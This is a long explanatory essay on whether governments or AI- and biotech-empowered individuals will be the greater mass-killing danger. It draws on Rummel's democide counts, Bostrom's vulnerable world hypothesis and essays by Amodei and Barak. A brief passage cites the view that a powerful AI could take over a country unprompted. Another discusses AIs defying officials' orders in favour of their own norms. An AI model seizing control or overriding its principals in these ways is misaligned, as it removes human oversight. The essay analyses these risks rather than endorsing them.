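# Do historical death tolls show who will be most dangerous once technology empowers individuals?

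## The question and the historical record

Over the twentieth century, governments shot, starved and worked to death tens of millions of unarmed people. No terrorist organization or lone attacker has come near that toll. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology could let a small group, or even one person, kill on a scale that once took an army or a secret police. People who work on AI governance and biosecurity disagree about who will pose the greater danger. The answer matters for policy because keeping a powerful tool out of private hands usually means leaving it with governments and a few companies, while spreading it widely puts it within reach of anyone who wants to do harm.

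The two sides of the comparison are usually called *state actors*, meaning governments, their armed forces, their security services and official weapons programs, and *non-state actors*, meaning anyone who acts without a government's backing, from an armed group to a lone attacker. People who discuss them often combine a claim about the past, that governments have killed the most people, with a forecast that governments will therefore remain the most dangerous actors. Historians can check the first claim. The forecast also assumes that whatever kept the death tolls of non-state actors low will continue to do so, so someone can accept the history in full and still reject the forecast.

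### Rummel's count

The best-known figures come from the American political scientist R. J. Rummel, who used the word *democide* for the murder of people by a government, excluding deaths in battle. The term covers massacres, genocides, deaths in forced-labor camps, famines that a government knowingly made worse, and bombing aimed at civilians. In *20th Century Democide*, Rummel estimated that governments killed almost 170 million people in these ways between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38.5 million battle deaths in all the wars of the same period. Fifteen regimes that each killed a million people or more account for 151 million of the total. Rummel also counted deaths caused by democracies, including those from Britain's food blockade during and after the First World War and from the British and American bombing of German and Japanese cities.

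Nobody could count most of these deaths directly, so Rummel collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes or groups. He split each regime's killing into the smallest pieces he could (a campaign, a camp system, a single year), set a low, a middle and a high figure for each piece, and added the pieces up. Where sets of estimates clashed, he kept the lowest low and the highest high and usually averaged the middle figures. In his example, one set of estimates for a year's deaths in Chinese labor camps is 1, 2 and 4.6 million, and another is 0.85, 2.5 and 3.5 million; the merged set is 0.85, 2.25 and 4.6 million. Where a source gave only a low figure, he doubled it to get a high one. His low and high totals for the Soviet Union alone differ by almost 98 million, and he thought the world total could conceivably be near 360 million.

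Rummel later raised the middle figure. His count for the whole century had been 174 million, and a notice on his website, also headed *20th Century Democide*, adds 38 million for the Chinese famine of 1958–62 and 50 million for colonial rule, which makes 262 million. He had previously entered the famine as zero. As he explained in Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005), he changed his mind about Mao after reading Jung Chang's *Wild Swans* and the biography of Mao that she wrote with Jon Halliday, and now held that the famine deaths were an intended consequence of policy. So about a third of the revised total depends on two judgments about what counts as murder by government, not on new counts of deaths.

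### Why historians dispute the figures

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's material on communist Yugoslavia and found that much of it was hearsay or unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. He also found that Rummel's middle estimate was far too high compared with demographic research and inconsistent with Rummel's own figures for the country's missing population. Dulić also criticized the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. An underestimate can't go below zero, but an overestimate has no upper limit, so averaging pulls the result upward. If a regime killed 200,000 people, the lowest possible estimate is zero, but a hostile pamphlet could claim two million, and the average of the two is one million. Rummel rejected the critique, and in *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that Rummel had avoided its central point, the quality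 of the sources.

The Soviet figure matters more to the total, since Rummel put it at 61.9 million for 1917–87. In *Crimes against humanity under communist regimes*, a Swedish review of the research, Karlsson and Schoenhals (2008) judged that number speculative and sweeping. They said the same of an estimate at the other extreme, which put Stalin's victims in the tens of thousands. The other estimates they report are lower than Rummel's. Several demographers and economic historians find about 10 million excess deaths between 1927 and 1938, while Robert Conquest, the British historian of Stalin's terror, gives 16 to 18 million for the same years. Alexander Yakovlev, who worked on Russia's rehabilitation commission under Boris Yeltsin, estimated that 20 to 25 million people died for political reasons or in prisons and camps under Lenin and Stalin, not counting famine deaths.

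Barbara Harff, a political scientist who spent her career studying genocide, wrote that Rummel's chosen numbers are almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses", and that his concept of democide is so wide that its totals must exceed any count of genocide. She gave the example of Nazi Germany. About 5.5 million people died in the Holocaust if one counts Jews, Roma and others whom the regime killed for their ethnicity, race, religion or nationality, whereas Rummel's total for the regime is 20.9 million. But Harff also defended him, because she thought country specialists ask too much of global data. Few perpetrators keep honest records, and she had to revise her own work. She lowered her estimate for Cambodia, which had been 1.9 to 3 million, after a CIA demographic study suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

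### Whether the ranking survives

It does, by a wide margin. The historian Daniel Goldhagen, in a passage from *Worse than War* quoted by Antony Loewenstein, gives 83 million as a conservative figure for the century's victims of mass murder, 127 million if deliberate famine is included, and 175 million or more if the higher estimates are right. Goldhagen counts mass murder by any perpetrator, so cutting Rummel's own list is a stricter test. In the revised table, reproduced by Library of Social Science, communist China, the Soviet Union and colonialism make up 189 million of the 262 million deaths. Removing all three, which no serious historian would do, leaves roughly 70 million. Dulić's objection to the Yugoslav entry matters far more for Rummel's method than for the total, because that entry is about 1 million.

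Private attackers have killed far fewer people. The deadliest terrorist attack, on September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000. The anthrax letters of the same year killed five, and no biological attack by an individual or small group has killed more. Both tolls come from *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) by Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics. To match the century's mass murderers at Goldhagen's conservative figure, private attackers would have needed to repeat September 11 about three times every four days for a hundred years. The Holocaust alone, on Harff's narrow count, killed about 1,800 times as many people as September 11.

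The ranking is less clear in single recent years, and for armed groups larger than a terrorist cell. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) tracks "one-sided violence", meaning armed force by a government or a formally organized group that kills at least 25 civilians in a year. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2025) reports that non-state actors caused most of these deaths in 2024, although fourteen governments also killed civilians that year. In 2025 the toll rose more than fourfold to about 76,500, the highest since 1994, according to *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (Uppsala University, 2026). The main reason was the massacre of civilians after the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, took the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The United Nations found that the RSF killed more than 6,000 people there in about three days, according to *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days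 during RSF attack* (Associated Press, 2026). The governments of Syria and Tanzania also killed civilians in 2025, according to Therese Pettersson of UCDP in an interview on Arizona Public Radio (2026).

These figures qualify the century's ranking less than they seem to. UCDP leaves out extrajudicial killings in custody, and much of the killing in Rummel's tally happened in camps and prisons. The RSF is also an unusual non-state actor. It evolved from the Janjaweed, a militia that Sudan's former ruler Omar al-Bashir funded, and became a formal force with his support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Sudan*. Rummel would have counted it as a government, since he treated rebels and warlords who controlled territory as de facto governments. With thousands of armed men and control of a city, the RSF resembles a state far more than it resembles a lone attacker, and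 the dispute over AI and biotechnology is about people who have no such forces or territory.

### From a record to a forecast

A death toll adds up what has already happened. To call one actor more dangerous than another is to speak of what may yet happen, and the natural measure is expected harm: the deaths in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome, over some stated period. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people represents the same expected loss as one who is certain to kill ten thousand. For a whole class of actors, the expected number of deaths breaks into four factors:

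**expected deaths = number of actors × chance that each tries × chance that a try succeeds × deaths per success**

As an invented example, suppose there are 200 governments, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a mass killing in a given year. Half of the attempts succeed, and each success kills a million people. That gives a million expected deaths a year, which is at least the right order of magnitude, since Goldhagen's conservative total averages about 830,000 a year and Rummel's revised total averages 2.6 million. Suppose there are also a million private individuals with some relevant training. One in a million tries in a given year, one try in a thousand succeeds, and each success kills a thousand people, which gives one expected death a year. If new tools raise the chance of success to one in ten and the deaths per success to ten million, the private total also becomes a million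 a year, even though no one has become more malicious.

The past would give little warning of such a change. Under the new conditions a success would come about once a decade, so there is a better than one-in-three chance that the first ten years would pass without any, leaving the record of deaths looking the same as before. A *base rate*, the frequency of something in past cases of the same kind, is a good guide only while the factors behind it stay the same. It also depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable. In Kaufman's figures, for example, the deadliest attack by a small group killed 3,000 people, but the deadliest biological one killed five.

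Deaths per success, one factor in the formula, is an average that a few extreme events can dominate. Multiplying the four averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. For example, if half of a thousand people are fanatics who each have a 2 percent chance of trying and no chance of succeeding, and the other half are experts who would succeed one time in ten but never try, the average chance of trying is 1 percent and the average chance of success is 5 percent. Multiplying these suggests half a successful attack, but the true expectation is zero. Much of the argument about individuals depends on how far malice and competence overlap, and on whether a tool can give malicious people the competence they lack.

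AI and biotechnology bear on the last two factors. Killing large numbers of people with bullets, camps or hunger takes many people, and so it takes an institution. A contagious disease spreads from person to person with no further effort from whoever released it, so the number of deaths no longer depends on the number of perpetrators. The barrier has been the knowledge, equipment and practical skill needed to obtain and handle a dangerous agent. Biotechnology lowers that barrier as methods become cheaper, more students learn them, and companies do laboratory work to order. An AI model might lower it further by giving expert advice based on the scientific literature, planning a project, and helping when something goes wrong. *Uplift* is the added chance of success that such a tool gives a person attempting a harmful task. Kaufman expected a future model with its safeguards removed to provide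 a great deal of uplift, but this was a prediction made in 2023, and he had no test results to report.

Those who fear individuals most therefore expect the third and fourth factors to rise for a very large number of people. Those who fear governments most doubt that the third will rise far for amateurs, and they point out that governments will have the same tools along with money, laboratories and police. They think AI will mainly affect the second and third factors for states. Rummel held that governments kill because their power is unchecked, and the checks he listed included divided bureaucracies, a free press and the fear of leaks. A ruler who can replace officials and informers with software has to persuade fewer people and faces less risk of leaks.

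Kaufman thinks the second factor will change for individuals as well. Terrorists have mostly used violence as a political tool. He is more worried about people who sincerely believe the world would be better without humans, for the sake of animals, ecosystems or an end to suffering. Such a person has no reason to carry out a small attack, which would only add to the misery, and so would be missing from any list of past attackers. If he is right, attempts have been rare partly because the means have been scarce, and they would not stay rare once the means arrived. The argument's weak point is that Kaufman doesn't estimate how many such people there are, saying only that the belief is uncommon "but it's also not that rare".

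## The case that governments will remain the greater danger

The people who most fear governments can point to well-known killers, so they don't have to guess how many people would destroy the world if they could. Their best argument identifies a cause rather than just extrapolating from past death tolls. They argue that unchecked power leads to mass killing, that many governments still have such power, and that AI will give them more of it. Past death tolls are then evidence about the cause, much as smokers' medical records are evidence about smoking, and the forecast holds as long as the cause remains.

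### Power as the cause

Rummel called his version the Power Principle: "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." The wording adapts Lord Acton's saying about power and corruption, but Rummel based the claim on his research into the causes of war and his count of democide. He argued that the more power a government has, the more its elite can act on whims, and the more it will make war and murder people at home and abroad. He also argued that the more its power is checked, the less it will do either. He placed the communist governments that killed tens of millions at one extreme and the many democracies that can hardly bring themselves to execute a serial murderer at the other.

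This claim is about opportunity more than motive. *Death by Government*, a Future of Freedom Foundation article on Rummel's book of the same name, identifies four leading motives in his cases: ideology, race, plunder, and the wish to terrify people into obedience. Rummel grouped them under one word because he thought that what the killers had in common mattered more. The forecast is more robust because it doesn't depend on predicting motives. People in 1900 could have recognized the danger of a ruler whom no court, parliament or newspaper could stop, even though nobody could have described the ideology of the Khmer Rouge. Unchecked power raises expected harm by making a government more likely to attempt mass killing, since nobody will punish its leaders, and more likely to succeed, since nobody can interrupt it.

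The Soviet Union after Stalin is harder for Rummel's principle to explain. The economist Bryan Caplan noted in an Econlib post (2005) that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. Yet both Communist Parties kept their monopolies on power, the Soviet one for more than three decades after Stalin died. A defender of Rummel could reply that power had passed from one man to a committee, whose members had good reason to stop killing one another. That may be right, but unless someone measures power separately from killing, the principle can explain any outcome after the fact. A safer claim is that unchecked power makes mass killing possible, and the person who holds it decides whether it happens. That claim still supports a forecast, because with nearly two hundred governments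 and a steady turnover of leaders, some unchecked rulers will be like Stalin.

### What governments have and private killers lack

In a 2017 post for Econlib, the economist David Henderson recalled first hearing of Hitler when he was about eight. He pictured a madman who had bought some tanks and was driving them down the highway towards Henderson's small Canadian town, and he assumed the police would deal with it. Years later, he was frightened to learn that Hitler employed the police.

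A private killer has to hide while preparing and usually has to finish before the police arrive, whereas a government commands the police, makes resistance a crime, and can go on killing for years on territory that outsiders can't enter. It pays for this with taxes, and if one campaign fails it can start another. Even very rich private organizations lack most of these advantages. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei observes that AI companies have data centers, expertise and influence over huge numbers of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what a company would have to do to build the tools of a dictatorship would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. Amodei runs one of these companies, Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, although he still names AI companies as a danger.

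Several of Henderson's readers objected to his claim that governments carried out the most murderous actions in history. One called it nearly a tautology, since the largest actions need the largest organizations, which are governments almost by definition. Another pointed to slavery, where private traders and plantation owners caused enormous suffering and needed a government only to permit it. Henderson answered that American governments also enforced slavery, since the law required Northerners to return runaways and Southern authorities forced local people to help hunt for them.

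The complaint about tautology is the more serious one. If governments top the list because killing millions of people used to require an enormous organization, they will stay there only as long as it still does. Those who fear individuals say biotechnology will soon remove that requirement. Those who fear governments point out that large organizations consist of people, who can refuse to take part.

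### Rulers who need fewer people

A dictator needs police, clerks, informers and soldiers to read letters, guard prisoners and shoot demonstrators, and he has to pay them, watch them and worry about what they will do in a crisis. Amodei's central claim about autocracies is that this dependence has limited their cruelty, because people often refuse to go beyond a certain point, and that AI would remove the limit. The idea is older than current AI systems. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes a leader who links autonomous weapons to systems that track people's movements, online activity and faces. This leader would no longer need a large police force or militia, so he would not have to buy its loyalty with a share of the country's wealth.

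According to Boaz Barak's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. In a country of 300 million people, the same share would be three million informants, each of whom might lie, leak or lose heart. The Soviet KGB went through several purges to ensure the loyalty of its own people. Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who was writing in a personal capacity, fears a bureaucracy of AI agents that is loyal to whoever trains or instructs the models and will never leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order.

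Barak doesn't think this requires any great scientific advance. Governments already have a monopoly on violence, so they don't need new weapons, and the models don't need to be brilliant. He asks readers to imagine that AI agents replace the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, and that its leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each agent would see one taxpayer and one apparently lawful order. A human auditor who reads the news may realize that all the targets belong to the same party. An AI agent that starts fresh with each task wouldn't have that chance, so it could take part in persecution even if its makers had carefully trained it to refuse.

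Amodei is more concerned with what much stronger systems could do. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. Surveillance systems might read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Personalized propaganda could influence someone over years. A ruler could also get strategic advice from AI on how to combine these tools. In March 2026, according to Business Today (2026), he said that soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful order, but a very small group, or even one leader, could in theory control ten million drones that carry out commands automatically.

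There is some evidence that rulers have depended on the people they rule. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, von Knebel (2026) finds that elites shared power partly because they needed mass armies and an educated workforce. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which fits the idea that governments gave people the vote in return for military service. If machines do the fighting and most of the work, rulers have less reason to make such bargains. Von Knebel cautions that modern democracy is young, so the sample is small and many other causes could be at work. He also found little correlation worldwide between an armed citizenry and democracy, so the fear of revolt is probably a weaker explanation than the need for soldiers.

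Dictators have also lost power when too many people stopped cooperating. The economist Arnold Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes a tally of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests brought down ten of them, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. Protests often succeed when the police or the army refuse to fire on the crowd. Software given the same order would fire unless someone had built it not to.

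Some writers on AI safety forums cite the death tolls of governments to argue that an AI should follow widely shared norms even when an official orders otherwise. Researchers often call an AI *aligned* when it reliably does what its user or maker intends. These writers reason that if governments have the worst record of any institution, and only their need for citizens held them back, an AI that faithfully obeys whoever is in office could be a disaster. But the death tolls don't show which norms an AI should follow, and people disagree about them. The proposal also moves power from officials to the company that trains the model. That might be an improvement in a dictatorship, but in a democracy it shifts a decision from officials whom voters can remove to a company whose staff they can't.

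### Dictatorships that might not end

The killing fell after Stalin and Mao died. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan (2008) asked what would happen if such relief stopped coming. He thinks the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, such states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession plans.

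Caplan looked for changes that would close off these exits, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* restates the main ones. A world government would have no free rivals, so its subjects could not see that people lived better elsewhere, and no foreign army could defeat it. Better surveillance would catch resistance early. Governments might learn to engineer behavior so that fewer people wanted to resist. Leaders who lived much longer would delay the successions, when regimes tend to soften. AI most directly affects surveillance, and Amodei's example of propaganda tailored to each person is close to the behavioral engineering Caplan had in mind.

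In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. If the risk is the same every year, that is about one chance in 20,000 per year. Caplan admitted that guesswork was involved, and he made the estimate long before today's AI systems, so the figure mainly indicates how seriously he took the possibility. He concluded from it that people who want a world government to protect everyone from catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat.

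### Whether this makes governments the greater danger

These are good reasons to expect states to stay dangerous, and perhaps become more so. They don't show that states will kill more people than small groups will, because that also depends on how dangerous small groups become, and the loyalty of secret policemen isn't evidence about that. If AI doubled the average yearly deaths on Goldhagen's conservative count, from about 830,000 to 1.66 million, one engineered pandemic per decade that killed 20 million people would still kill more, an average of two million a year. The doubling and the pandemic are both invented, but they show that even if governments become much more dangerous, small groups could still kill more people.

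After discussing individuals who might use AI to make biological weapons, Amodei writes that we should worry "likely substantially more so" about people who use AI to seize or hold power, who will probably be larger and more established actors. But he doesn't compare death tolls. In these passages, he gives a casualty estimate only for a biological attack, which he thinks could kill millions or more, and none for repression. Barak makes the more modest claim that the risks to democracy are no less catastrophic than bioweapons, and that AI companies should track them in the same way.

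Much of what these writers fear from governments is repression rather than killing. A ruler who can identify every opponent before they organize may have less need of massacres than Stalin did, and could keep millions of people frightened and obedient with a few thousand arrests. Amodei notes that China already uses AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs. Von Knebel points out that rulers who don't need their citizens' labor might still provide for them to keep the peace, as the oil-rich Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable ones. A thousand years of that might be worse than a pandemic, depending on how one weighs freedom against lives. But it would add little to a death toll, so anyone who takes this view can't use Rummel's measure to compare the two dangers.

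The claim that human reluctance limited past dictators also needs qualification. Twentieth-century dictators found enough people to staff their camps and enough officials to seize grain from starving villages. Reluctance to obey probably threatens a regime's hold on power more than it limits the regime's killing, since a few hesitant generals can end a dictatorship but a few hesitant guards rarely stop a massacre. If so, AI would mainly make murderous governments last longer.

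AI may also be less useful to a dictator than he hopes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, discusses the mistakes such systems make. If a government scanned 100 million people for 10,000 real plotters, using a system that judges each person correctly 99 percent of the time, it would flag 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people. Roughly 99 out of every 100 suspects would be innocent. False alarms on that scale create grievances and overwhelm the security services. That is a problem for a regime that wants to look competent and keep popular support, but it would matter less to someone like Stalin, whose police arrested innocent people in great numbers anyway.

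One reader of Kling's post suggested that a government that runs on software would still need people to build and maintain it, so autocrats will have to extend their control from the army and the police to certain engineers and programmers. That group is much smaller, and easier to watch or bribe. The argument also assumes that AI systems will obey their owners. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply to Amodei, the blogger Zvi agrees that anyone who controls a sufficiently powerful AI could take over a country, but he thinks such an AI could also take over without anyone's instructions. If he is right, a dictator who replaced his staff with AI might not remain in charge for long, though his subjects would probably be no safer.

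Non-state groups will get these tools too. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Mexican cartel CJNG already uses drones and AI tools, and argues that such weapons are moving from national budgets to well-funded criminal organizations. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-state actors within two decades. States would still have far more of them. The Pentagon is running a secret competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, and the US Army has a program to buy drones in large numbers. When each side has the same kind of drone, numbers matter a great deal, and governments can afford the most. This argument is much weaker for a contagious disease, because a government's stockpile of weapons does nothing to slow an outbreak that someone else started.

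### What the record of democracies implies

By Rummel's count, the more democratic a government is, the less democide it commits. His remedy, as quoted on the publisher's page for another of his books, *Power Kills*, was "to foster democratic freedom and to democratize coercive power and force". Anyone who relies on his data to distrust all governments equally is ignoring his main result. If checks on power reduce killing as much as he thought, the sensible lesson is to strengthen them, and it matters a great deal which government has the AI.

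Taking power away from governments altogether doesn't look safe either. One of Henderson's readers quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker. By Pinker's figures, about 15 percent of people in societies without a state died violently, compared with about 3 percent in the earliest states. Kings stopped their subjects from killing one another, if only to keep collecting taxes from them. These are rates rather than totals, and they come from small societies very unlike a modern country without a government. Still, they count against the idea that spreading the power to kill among many people makes everyone safer. Henderson conceded the point and said he would think about it.

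Rummel's finding is less reassuring about what democracies do abroad. His tally includes civilians killed by British and American blockades and bombing. Foreigners can't vote against a government that kills them, as its own citizens can. A democracy with a commanding lead in AI would have more power over other countries than any democracy has had before, and its domestic checks would protect those countries only as far as its own voters cared about them.

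Checks on a government's power over its own citizens may depend on its need for people to carry out its orders. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of worries, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies with large data centers. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but he fears that AI tools could get around them because they need so few operators. Zvi goes further and thinks the foundations of democracy will stop working by default, because the state will no longer need many people to run the economy, fight its wars or carry out its will. Barak is more hopeful, because AI can also make it easier to monitor officials, and he thinks mass surveillance is hard to hide from safeguards because it involves so many requests.

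People who fear governments can't assume that the good record of democracies in Rummel's data will continue, because they argue that AI is undermining the conditions that produced it. But the same reasoning applies to private individuals, whose death toll has been low under conditions that may also be changing.

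## The case that individuals and small groups will become the greater danger

People who worry most about private attackers accept that governments have killed far more people, but they expect technology to let people kill on that scale without a large organization. The number of people able to kill millions could then grow from a few rulers to millions of private citizens, a few of whom will want to do it. This argument began in 2000 as a warning about several technologies and has since narrowed to a claim about AI and disease.

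### Knowledge as a weapon

Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). In the twentieth century, he wrote, building nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs also tended to be large. He thought that the twenty-first century's weapons, based on genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge would be enough, so he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He feared that the power to do great evil would spread beyond nation-states, in "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

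Joy was most afraid of things that, unlike bombs, can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms. He also pointed out that governments had developed the older weapons mostly in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies to sell. The same research could be used to treat patients or to kill people, and he could not imagine governments confining it to national laboratories.

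Joy's example of an extreme individual was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who hated modern technology and whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. With the same motive and a molecular biologist's skills, he might have killed more people.

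Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, an approach he called relinquishment. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he told it, officials realized that such weapons took enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so an American program would arm rogue nations and terrorists.

Joy thought scientists would quite likely learn within 20 years to build molecular "assemblers", machines that put together almost any object from its smallest parts, but nobody has. His warning about biology depends less on that timetable, because diseases already copy themselves. He also didn't estimate how many people would use the new weapons if they could.

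### Fewer killers for more victims

The political scientist Daniel Deudney coined the word *omniviolence* for what could follow if such weapons became available to almost everyone. In a Nautilus article, Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, explains the idea through the ratio of killers to killed, which Torres says is falling. The 19 hijackers of September 11 killed roughly 160 people each. Torres compares present-day violence with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people program millions of tiny armed drones to recognize their targets and send them into New York by truck. If one drone in ten killed someone, a million people would die, more than 300,000 for each attacker. Russell argues that millions of guns are little use without a million soldiers, whereas a few people could program and launch the drones.

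The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people give up some of their freedom to a state in return for protection from one another. Torres concludes that the state can't provide this protection if anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere. Torres takes an example from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*. A man in California infected the computers of women and teenage girls with spyware and blackmailed them. He went to prison for six years, but he might have gone free if he had lived in a country without the means or the will to prosecute him.

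The ratio is useful, but it falls for governments as well. The autonomous weapons that Amodei fears would let a dictator kill with fewer soldiers, just as Russell's would let a gang kill with fewer gunmen. Private attackers gain more than governments only when an attack needs so few people that they can prepare it in secret. A secret police force doesn't gain this advantage from needing a tenth of its staff, because it doesn't have to hide. Russell's attack is also hypothetical, and one hypothetical case can't establish a trend. Torres concedes that the new technologies may empower people less than expected, or that attackers may lag behind defenders.

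### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal Global Policy in 2019. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent something. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than particular care.

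Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons to show what such a technology might look like. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

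In this version, Szilard can't keep the secret for long. Other physicists have no reason to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it means more people know. Even if he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics and universities close their physics departments, the expelled students try to guess the reason, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

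The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is a general version of the story. If technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He means a world with three features:

- States can't reliably watch and stop every person or small group that is planning something nearly everyone abhors.
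- Countries have no dependable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion, more than four times Rummel's revised total for a century of government killing.

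### When a few people are enough

The easy bomb story illustrates what Bostrom calls a *type-1* vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to create this vulnerability, and vice versa. If any untrained person could make a hydrogen bomb in a kitchen in an afternoon, civilization would be vulnerable because hundreds of people would each destroy a city, even though none of them could destroy civilization alone. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend the year making a disease that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

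A little arithmetic shows why he expects someone to try. Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and that each has the same small, independent chance *p* of attempting it in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose that *p*, the yearly chance that a person able to attack will try to, is one in ten million, a figure invented for this example. If 10,000 people are able to attack, the chance of an attempt is about 0.1 percent a year. If 100 million are, the expected number of attempts is ten a year, and at least one is almost certain. Bostrom's list of possible motives includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He adds that the first such attack would show everyone that it could be done, so the idea would occur to more people.

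He also says that if five semi-skilled people could make a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. His evidence is that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. This is good evidence that some groups want weapons of mass destruction, but weaker evidence that they would release something that might kill most of their own followers. Aum Shinrikyo, which believed the world was about to end, seems more likely to have done so than al-Qaeda, which had political aims and hoped to win over the world's Muslims.

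Private attackers are only part of Bostrom's concern. In a *type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors gain a strong incentive to use weapons they already have. He imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear forces by striking first, so each had reason to attack out of fear of the other. In a *type-2b* vulnerability, small harms by huge numbers of ordinary people add up to a disaster, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. A *type-0* vulnerability is a technology with a hidden flaw that devastates civilization by accident, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Governments are the main danger in type-2a, so the paper doesn't support a simple ranking of individuals above states.

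Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though readers sometimes take him to be claiming that it is. He says that arguing for the hypothesis is not a main purpose of the paper, but he claims that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no probability that a black ball exists and no date for finding one. He discusses remedies, including the worldwide surveillance for which the paper is best known, to show what it would take to make a vulnerable world safe. A world can also stop being vulnerable if someone invents an affordable defense.

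### Hanson's doubts

In November 2018, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias. He noted that many people in technology were saying that guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking were making small groups steadily more destructive. He was skeptical because he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of their theoretical deadliness. By that measure, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that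 small actors can do.

This is a serious objection to the idea that the ratio of killers to killed has been falling for private attackers. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who doesn't claim a steady trend. The easy bomb would have arrived all at once, and a chart of private killings from the year before would have shown nothing unusual. Sandberg's comparison also uses the cost of the weapon, which may differ from what the attacker pays. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that someone who steals a nuclear weapon doesn't pay to build it. Joy similarly feared that the first person to develop a dangerous method might spend a fortune, but the next could copy it for almost nothing.

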